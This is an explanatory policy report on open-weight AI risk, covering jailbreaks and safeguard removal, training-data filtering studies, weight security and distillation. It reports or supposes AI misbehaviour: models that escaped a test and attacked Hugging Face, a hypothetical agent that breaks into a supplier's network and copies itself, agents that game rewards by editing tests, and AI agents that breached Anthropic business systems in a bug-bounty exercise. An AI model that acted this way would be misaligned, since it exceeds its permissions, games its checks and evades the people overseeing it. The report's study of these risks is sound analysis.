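Safeguards inside the weights are easy to remove. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 stated that users who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist clever prompts. When AISI tested V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, but asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply. Closed models also have jailbreaks, as the Amazon researchers showed with Fable 5. Anthropic could block that jailbreak for every customer, but people with bad intentions will not install a safer version of Kimi K3.

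Developers could avoid some of this by ensuring that an open model never learns the most dangerous material. Amodei mentioned one promising method, training models in separable modules, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched. He wants each model tested to determine whether such methods work well enough.

### Loss of control with no operator

Unlike misuse, loss of control after release does not require anyone to have bad intentions. Suppose a small firm downloads an open-weight model and uses it as an agent to maintain the firm's computers. To finish a task, the agent breaks into a supplier's network and takes a password it needs. Because the model runs on the firm's own machines, only the firm can intervene, and it has to notice the break-in first. If the agent has copied itself to a machine that nobody checks, there may be no operator to contact.

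Parts of this story have already happened with closed models. OpenAI models escaped a test in July and attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was running them. Uren expects open-weight models to be capable of similar hacking soon. Kimi K3 has completed "The Last Ones" once, which is early evidence for this, though people had told the model to attack in that test.

The best reply is that a runaway copy of Kimi K3 could run on few machines, because it would need 1.56 terabytes of fast memory, or somewhat less if compressed. Whoever owns such a machine pays for its electricity and can switch it off. There is also still no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse, as Tse and colleagues noted. Both points could weaken with time, since developers keep fitting the abilities of large models into smaller ones, and the missing evidence would come from an accident. A regulator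 that waited for the accident could not then withdraw the model. This is the main reason to test open models for loss of control before release, even though the case for restricting them on this ground is still mostly theoretical.

### Who benefits from open weights

The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use. Hugging Face gave them an example that same month. Closed models refused to analyse the attack on its systems because the companies hosting them could not tell whether the requests came from a victim or an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

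Amodei doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Software favours defenders more, because a company can write a patch in hours and send it to millions of machines, although many owners install it late. A policy could reasonably treat the two fields differently. It could also give trusted defenders closed models with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic's Glasswing programme does, but a victim would need access before the attack begins.

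Independent researchers also benefit from open weights, and AISI's own Model Transparency team uses them for some of its work. Amodei accepts many of the letter's claims, but not that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. A developer could instead give vetted researchers access to the weights, but it would then decide who could examine its model, unless a law decided that.

Amodei disputes the benefit to competition least. Open models are cheap, and customers can adapt them and switch hosting providers. Most governments and universities will never be able to build a frontier model. If the United States closed its open models, these users would probably build on Chinese ones, according to an article in Just Security. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, objects that open weights slow progress by discouraging investment in new frontier models. Truth on the Market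 replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and closed models. But a model that is very good for competition could still help someone make a biological weapon, so the economic argument does not remove the case for testing.

The argument about power is older than Kimi K3. In July 2023 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, published the essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Several researchers had just proposed licences for frontier models. Howard replied that nobody can guarantee that every use of a general-purpose model will be safe, just as nobody can for a computer or a printing press. He argued that if only a few companies could hold the strongest models, they and their governments would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, and people who wanted power would try to seize those models. He preferred to regulate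 harmful uses and let society defend itself with the same models.

Sacks made a narrower version of this argument in July 2026, writing that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. The companies add in the letter that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", which could be breached or go wrong without outsiders knowing.

Openness does not spread power evenly, though. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but a state with a million chips can run far more copies than a university with ten. Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government could have a secret model. That could still happen if every commercial model were open, and the government could use the published weights to help it. Howard's argument is strongest against licences that let incumbents decide who may compete. It is weaker against a test that applies equally to every model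 above a certain capability level, provided the companies being tested do not write the test.

### How long closed models stay ahead

The longer open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the more time defenders have to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag at less than a year. AISI's July 2026 estimate is more precise but covers only hacking. AISI matched each leading open model with a closed model that performed about as well, and counted the time between their release dates.

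| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few of them. It says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not tune its set-up for them. It also warns that the figures do not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

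Whether Kimi K3 has caught up with the best closed models depends on the measure. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation "The Last Ones", in April, and Kimi K3 completed it in July. However, the best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, and Kimi K3 in one. That difference may not matter to an attacker who can retry freely. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But against a real company, each failure might alert the defenders, which does not happen in the simulation.

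AISI's hardest test network, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that, with their safeguards off, these two OpenAI models had beaten the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never beaten it. OpenAI had unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). As an illustration, suppose an open-weight model follows after the same lag that AISI measured in July.

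- With a lag of four to seven months, the open equivalent would arrive between 3 January and 3 April 2027.
- With the older lag of six to ten months, it would arrive between 3 March and 3 July 2027.

On the shorter estimate, defenders who first heard of the danger on 1 December had between five weeks and four months left. These dates are not a forecast. Counting from the model's wider release, which OpenAI delayed, would move them later, and the jump in ability may be harder to copy than earlier ones.

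During such an interval, software companies can use the closed models to find and repair flaws before others discover them, and ordinary organisations can install updates and basic protections, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged. Governments can ask to test the open model before its weights come out. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days before releasing its weights, which gave CAISI and AISI time for a limited assessment, although no law obliged the company to wait and the testers had no power to stop the release. Replacing old equipment that can no longer receive updates would take much longer than a few months.

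### What US law can reach

US export law is poorly suited to a model like Kimi K3 because it controls what leaves the United States, and these weights came from China. Foreigners can generally download American open-weight models without a licence because the law excludes published information.

Congress or the Commerce Department could change that exclusion. But to enforce a licence for every foreign download, a website would have to check who its users are, and the model would no longer be open in the ordinary sense. An article in Just Security warned that such checks would harm domestic innovation while doing little about foreign risks or misuse by Americans. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

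Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would make it harder for US companies to do business with it. A programmer who downloads Kimi K3 sends Moonshot nothing, so listing the company would restrict paid services and partnerships more effectively than free downloads. The government might instead order Hugging Face, a US company, to delete the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* described an outright ban as nearly impossible to enforce, because people can keep and run their own copies.

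An order to delete or withhold weights would also raise the question of whether the First Amendment protects weights as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it protects source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights are different because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks, and weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. An opposing article in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to the strongest protection because they are made from human expression and produce more of it.

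No court has settled the matter. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they still classify a restriction on open release as a prior restraint, a rule that stops expression before it happens and that US courts view with special suspicion. The First Amendment could still apply even though Moonshot is a Chinese company, because Americans have rights as readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

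Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that, given the uncertainty, any licensing system should include First Amendment protections from the start. Courts in older film censorship cases required censors to decide quickly and judges to review those decisions promptly. The June order to Anthropic provided for neither, and a licensing law for open weights written the same way would be easy to challenge.

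A US ban would also not stop a criminal gang in another country from downloading Kimi K3 from a foreign website. China's government is best placed to stop Moonshot from publishing its next model, but it has not decided what to do. President Xi Jinping called for openness at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, but in the same speech asked for AI that is secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this as a sign that Beijing is still looking for a balance. Uren notes reports that China may restrict exports of new open-weight models, and doubts that Chinese leaders will long accept the public release of powerful hacking tools.

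### Chips as an indirect limit

The United States has more influence over the chips Chinese companies use to train their models. Amodei argues that China makes too few advanced chips to overtake the American frontier without foreign ones. Restricting chips would slow a secret military programme as well as a public release like Kimi K3, and officials would not have to decide whether weights are speech. Distillation weakens this control, because a company that trains its model on another model's answers needs less computing power to catch up.

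Chinese companies had got around the chip rules by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such data centres entirely.

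That would give defenders more time, though the amount would vary. If Moonshot were the only open-weight developer and published every six months, an average of three months would pass between a new closed capability and Moonshot's next release. If it published every year, the average would be six months. Other developers' releases would offset some of the added delay, and American and European developers would keep their chips.

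Critics doubt that export controls achieve their purpose. Truth on the Market recommends abandoning controls that fail and impose serious costs, and Amodei himself describes smuggling as rampant. Chip controls also delay a translation model as much as one that can attack networks. They can do nothing about Kimi K3, which is already public.

### Three proposals and six failures

| Failure | Ban on Chinese models in US businesses | Mandatory tests before release | Chip controls on China |
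|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Little effect on criminals | Could stop a dangerous release where the law applies | Delay |
| Theft | None | None, unless the tests cover security | A Chinese thief has fewer chips to run the stolen model |
| Loss of control inside the developer | None | None, if tests come only before release | Slows Chinese developers only |
| Loss of control after release | Fewer US firms run these models | Could find some dangerous tendencies in time | Delay |
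| Secret development by a rival state | None | None | Slows it |
| Concentration of power | Worse, by removing competitors | Depends on who sets the test and who is exempt | Strengthens US companies and the US government |

The ban performs worst, which helps explain why neither Amodei nor the letter's signatories wanted it. Mandatory testing covers more, but only in countries that require it. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons because it would suffer from them too.

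A test before release would also come too late to prevent an accident during training or internal use. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a separate letter about that problem the day after Amodei's post. The signatories, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research.

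## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training data

A developer gives up control of a model when it publishes the weights, but it chooses the training data before then. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, where anyone who removes the refusals can reach it. People who download or steal the weights can get much less from a model that never learned the subject. Regulators could therefore try to control the text, code and biological sequences used to train models. Some developers already filter this material voluntarily.

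### How filtering works

A developer who wants a model to know ordinary biology, but not the parts most useful for making weapons, can filter its training data in two steps. First, a keyword search flags documents that contain suspicious terms. This takes little enough computing power to run on hundreds of millions of documents, but it also flags harmless ones, because a word such as "pathogen" appears in school textbooks and farming news. Then a classifier, a small AI model trained on labelled examples, estimates how likely each flagged document is to contain the unwanted material.

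The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen cut-off, and can replace them with harmless ones to keep the amount of training text the same. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous documents but also deletes more useful science. After training, the developer tests the model on the removed subject, on neighbouring subjects it should still know, and on unrelated ones such as law. If the filter has worked, only the model's score on the removed subject falls.

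Mistakes in filtering training data are expensive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed dangerous material, and then has to restart training. The filter also has to work in every language on the internet.

Many developers filter training data for reasons other than keeping out dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing personal data and sexual content from the training data of Beam, a language model, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

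### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

The best-known public test of the idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, Britain's AISI and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch on different versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, about one four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. A less strict version added a classifier in the final stage and removed only 4.96% of the documents there. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

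The researchers measured the effect with harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons. Models can do well on such tests without knowing the subject. In the original question set, always picking the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and they showed no overall loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

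The team then tried to restore the knowledge by hostile fine-tuning, with up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, added after pre-training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one at the end.

Tse and colleagues warn that customers can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it on ordinary data. In the experiment, fine-tuning on unrelated text did not affect the filtered models, but it quickly undid "circuit breaking", an alternative safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject.

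Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions and put a summary of the relevant research paper before each one, and the filtered models answered well. They lacked the filtered knowledge but could still use it when it was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

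Other attempts at filtering have gone less well. *Open Technical Problems* reports that OpenAI found one version ineffective for its gpt-oss models. Developers publish so little about their filters that outsiders can't easily tell why one works and another doesn't.

### The cost of putting the knowledge back

When the study came out, Casper told the University of Oxford that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". A year later, that claim looks too strong. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing. They assume that the 305 million tokens are enough to restore the lost ability, which is more pessimistic than the original account. But even if a full recovery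 took ten times as much computing, it would cost less than $1,000.

The original paper partly anticipated this. It acknowledged that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost, and suggested that finding good data would be harder. Building the harmless test questions and their accompanying documents had cost other researchers over $200,000, and a set of dangerous documents might require rarer expertise. The $100 estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data, so it is a lower limit on the real cost.

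O'Brien (2026), the paper's lead author, now worries that *Deep Ignorance* was too optimistic and that companies have come to treat filtering as a robust solution. In 2025 he played down attacks that give a model the missing information, because a person who could find the right documents could simply read them. He changed his mind after AI agents began to automate much of his own work. Agents make him far more productive even though he already knows how to program, and they could do the same for someone who already has dangerous documents.

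Filtering is therefore better at stopping an impulsive user than an organised group. The impulsive user has to find the right material and learn to fine-tune a model, or find a copy that someone else has altered.

### Finer filters and active suppression

A news article about a hospital's budget might contain one paragraph on drug doses, and filtering out the whole document would lose the rest of the article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

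The largest filtered model did about as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to reducing the computation by a factor of about 30. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology.

Rathi and Radford found that, for medicine, models trained on token-filtered data learned to refuse better than models trained on unfiltered data. Critics had suggested the opposite, that a model must understand a dangerous subject to recognise which questions to refuse.

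In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the pre-training text and also repeatedly pushed the model, during pre-training, to become worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as many medical tokens as after filtering alone to bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the unfiltered model's level. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, a $100 attack would cost about $2,000. One person could still afford that, although collecting 20 times as much specialised text might be a bigger obstacle.

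### Knowledge that a developer can remove

A filtered model is also less useful to a vaccine researcher. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for trusted users, but training two frontier models is extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible way to avoid this cost, the modular training by AE Studio and Anthropic that Amodei mentioned in July.

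The method, called GRAM, adds a small group of extra processing units to the model for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses its general knowledge to predict the next word, but the training mainly changes the virology group, so most of what the model learns about virology is stored there. The developer can later delete the group and most of the knowledge with it, or keep the group for a vetted laboratory. With four groups, one training run can produce sixteen (2⁴) versions of the model.

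The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with groups for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a group worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and the remaining model resisted hostile fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one. GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. Unlabelled virology text gets past a filter and trains the whole model, but with GRAM much of the learning from that text still took place in the virology group.

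The largest model in these experiments had five billion parameters. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that the tests measured how well models predicted text, not whether they could carry out real tasks. The company has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will.

GRAM would also protect less against theft than filtering does. A filtered model lacks the dangerous knowledge even if its weights are stolen, but a developer using GRAM would keep the complete version on its servers for trusted customers, and a thief could take it. The developer, or a government instructing it, would also decide who counts as trusted and so gain more power over researchers.

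### Hacking and ordinary code

Dangerous and useful knowledge overlap more in computer security than in most of biology, because a defender has to find a flaw before repairing it. In October 2026 Moonshot tried to separate the two in Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed security-related material and kept general programming.

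Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security content in its general data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both.

It then compared the model with a version trained on unfiltered data. On Moonshot's own test of whether a model can write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts and the filtered one solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model was still better at hacking than Kimi K3.

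Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The new filter therefore applied only after the base model had finished pre-training, which is one likely reason for its small effect. The result is weak evidence of what a filter could do from the start of training. Any filter might do little better, though, because a model trained on how the Linux operating system works has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

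Moonshot defends the release by saying that it does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This argument about marginal risk leaves out the closed models' safeguards, as do the test scores for Kimi K3.

### Restricting the biological data itself

Some biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They are smaller than frontier language models, and their developers usually publish the weights. Evo 2's developers trained it on DNA from a vast range of organisms but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. There was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so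 nobody could say how much the exclusion had achieved.

Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison with a different family of models, trained on proteins. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

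Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance for about $80 at most. Most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, and performance on some other families barely fell. A regulator who knows only that a developer excluded viruses therefore knows little about what the model can do with any particular virus.

An official could instead control the data at its source. Researchers proposed in *Science* in 2026 that biological datasets be graded by Biosecurity Data Level, a five-tier scale modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Most biological data would remain open. Restrictions would tighten with each tier and apply only to the small share of data most likely to give a model dangerous abilities, such as measurements linking a pathogen's genes to how easily it spreads.

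Grading would work best for measurements that nobody has published yet, because producing them takes a laboratory, money and time, so an attacker who wanted to undo a filter would lack the data. It can do much less about sequences already in public databases, since people all over the world hold copies. It would also slow down vaccine researchers who had to apply for access, and give whoever approved the applications considerable influence over the field. A government with its own laboratories could still produce the data in secret.

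### What the law requires developers to disclose

Neither the European Union nor California requires developers to filter dangerous science out of their training data. Both require them to publish a description of that data, mainly so that copyright holders and the public can learn what a model was trained on.

| | EU AI Act | California's Assembly Bill 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU, including open-weight ones | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians |
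| In force | Since August 2025; models already on the market have until August 2027 | Since January 2026 |
| What the developer must publish | A summary of its main data sources, including the websites it copied most from | A summary of its datasets, including their sources, copyright status, personal data and any cleaning |
| Must it remove dangerous knowledge? | No | No |

A novelist could use such a summary to find out whether a developer had copied from a site that hosts pirated books, but a biosecurity official would learn much less from it, because a list of large websites does not show how many virology papers the developer kept. The EU's template also covers how the developer removed illegal content, but most dangerous science is legal to publish.

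More detail would help, but a complete public list of the documents a developer had removed would save an attacker the work of finding them. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs as a precaution. Developers could show such a list to a regulator in confidence and publish the filter's effects instead. Maier suggests asking other companies for the kind of comparison that Moonshot released, which tests the same model with and without the filter. The result of a hostile fine-tuning test would also help, since such fine-tuning could raise a score that was low at release.

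### Models that can work it out

A commenter on O'Brien's work objected that a model trained on enough chemistry and physics might work out a dangerous procedure for itself. The commenter argued that the model would reconstruct the missing knowledge with the same reasoning that makes it useful, so removing that ability would make the model less useful. O'Brien himself expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

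The experiments on scale seem to suggest the opposite. Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues all found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models, when each filtered model was compared with an unfiltered one of the same size. But Roland and colleagues note that in absolute terms their larger models were still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones. All these models were also much smaller than frontier models, and none of the tests required them to reason for hours with tools. The results are encouraging about memory but don't resolve the objection about reasoning.

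One way to avoid the problem is to build models that know less. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, which O'Brien quotes, the British MP Sarah Edwards questioned "why we need to train them on everything in the world entirely". She suggested that public services might need models only for specific tasks. A model that processes tax forms does not need to know virology, but this approach does not help with a general assistant, whose customers want it to answer questions on any subject.

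Another limit is that a filter covers only one company's model. The removed pages are still on the internet, where an agent with a search tool can read them and a developer in another country can train on them. A company might even accidentally restore the removed knowledge by later training its filtered model on the outputs of an unfiltered one.

### Behaviour that comes from rewards

Filtering training data is better at limiting what a model knows than at changing how it behaves. Models trained on data without toxic text have sometimes been easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so removing them leaves a gap in what the model knows. They suggest that a model can learn to be rude or to go along with harmful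 requests from almost any text, because these tendencies don't require such knowledge.

Loss of control could arise in the same way. Suppose a company rewards a programming agent whenever its code passes a set of tests. The agent discovers that it can edit the tests, and training reinforces this because it earns the reward. The agent did not need to read about cheating, so the company has no document to remove. It would have to fix the reward or watch the agent more closely.

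Training data can still affect how dangerous such an agent is. An agent that knew little about hacking would find it harder to break out of a test environment, and O'Brien hopes to learn whether filters can remove that knowledge without making the model worse at ordinary programming. He also notes that future models will be trained on detailed accounts of how OpenAI's models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, unless developers filter them out. Nobody knows how much such accounts would help a model attempting the same.

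Some researchers are trying to remove bad behaviour after a model has learned it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea behind GRAM to reinforcement learning, in models with up to eight billion parameters. An automatic monitor flags suspected cases, and training directs what the model learns from them into a removable part. The monitors in these experiments had systematic blind spots, as a real company's monitors would. A rule about training data would not cover this method, so a regulator who wanted developers to use it would have to write rules about how developers reward and monitor their models.

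## How a closed model's abilities leave the lab by theft and distillation

A closed model's abilities can reach outsiders even if the developer never publishes the weights. An intruder or a dishonest employee can copy them. A competitor without the weights can use distillation, which means asking the model millions of questions and training another model on the answers. Theft gives the attacker the complete model, while distillation usually produces a weaker imitation.

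### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for judging how well a developer guards its weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies. The report focuses on weights because everything that is expensive about a model goes into them. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole such a model could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

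Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can remember a model's design, and many engineers need to know it. Much of the training data comes from public websites. But few people need to read the full weights, so a company can let staff and customers use a model through software that prevents copying.

Large files also make theft easier to notice if a company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, but nearly five months at one megabit per second, which would give staff much longer to notice.

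RAND defined five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Most of those agencies' top-priority operations |

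A developer has to defend against many kinds of attack at once. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a study in which researchers identified 38 and estimated how feasible each was for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to states. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

By 2024, RAND had counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Somebody posted a Meta language model online in 2023, and Mistral, a French developer, confirmed a leak in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed no confirmed theft of a closed model's weights. This may be because both companies had already given the model files to selected outsiders.

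### What developers have promised and reached

Some developers base their security on what a model can do. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection around SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard designed to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

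Developers do not publish the security level they have reached, as a speaker notes in *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI on data centres and model weights. The available evidence suggests that none has reached SL5. The first revision of a detailed standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), contributors to the RAND study called for a national "sprint" to reach SL5.

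A commercial model is hard to protect partly because it has to be online all the time. A government can keep a secret file on a computer with no outside connections, but a company cannot do this with a model that millions of customers are using. It could isolate an unreleased model, but its own researchers and AI agents would still need to use it.

A regulator who required SL3 or SL4 would have to inspect the company's practices, because the level describes how well the defences work, which the regulator can't learn from the weights. The company would probably have to show the regulator the detailed results in confidence, because publishing them could help attackers.

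### A recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI found a recording device hidden in a conference room. The company reported it to the FBI, which arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Prosecutors charged the engineer with trying to intercept conversations. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI saw no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. The complaint did not explain what the recordings were for. In November, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

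The case is therefore an alleged attempt at eavesdropping by an insider, and it provides no evidence that a state was involved or that anyone stole a model. But a conversation between researchers can be valuable in itself. A brief exchange or a glance at a screen is enough to pass on some of the methods and design know-how that make models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), published two months before the device turned up, proposes a separate set of five security levels for such methods and know-how.

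A rival who learned a better training method would still need chips, data and skilled staff to use it, but could apply it to every later model, whereas stolen weights gradually go out of date. Protecting know-how is also harder on a lab's staff than protecting weights. Guards can watch a server with little effect on research, but researchers who aren't allowed to discuss their work with colleagues will find fewer mistakes, including ones that affect safety.

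### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

Later in October the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and workplace messages on Slack, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws.

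Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems through another company's software. According to Ifeng's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relayed reporting by the Washington Post, the agents reached some business contacts and basic account records, but not the weights, the AI systems' code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic added that Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

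The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral called it a wake-up call and said it showed a serious gap between new forms of attack and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Anthropic benefits when people don't worry about this kind of attack, while Cathedral benefits from the worry because it sells AI security tools to companies and the US government.

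Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. His reading seems fair. Anthropic kept its most valuable files separate from its office software, and the separation worked. But some of the Slack messages discussed advanced models, so the intruders came closer to the company's know-how than to its weights.

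Outsiders have also used a restricted model without obtaining its weights. According to Fortune (2026), members of a private online group used Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, on the day the company announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic could end this kind of access once it knew about it, but it could not have done so if the group had copied the weights.

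### How distillation works

In distillation, the developer of a "student" model sends questions to a "teacher" model, keeps the good answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. If the teacher solves a programming problem in twenty steps, for example, training slightly changes the student's weights at each step so that the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. After thousands of examples, the student can solve similar problems that were not in its training data.

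Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small public example of distillation in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including the researchers' paper, found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

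The teacher can also write practice problems for reinforcement learning, or grade the student's attempts so that training reinforces the best ones. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, which is uncontroversial. The dispute is about using a competitor's model as the teacher without permission.

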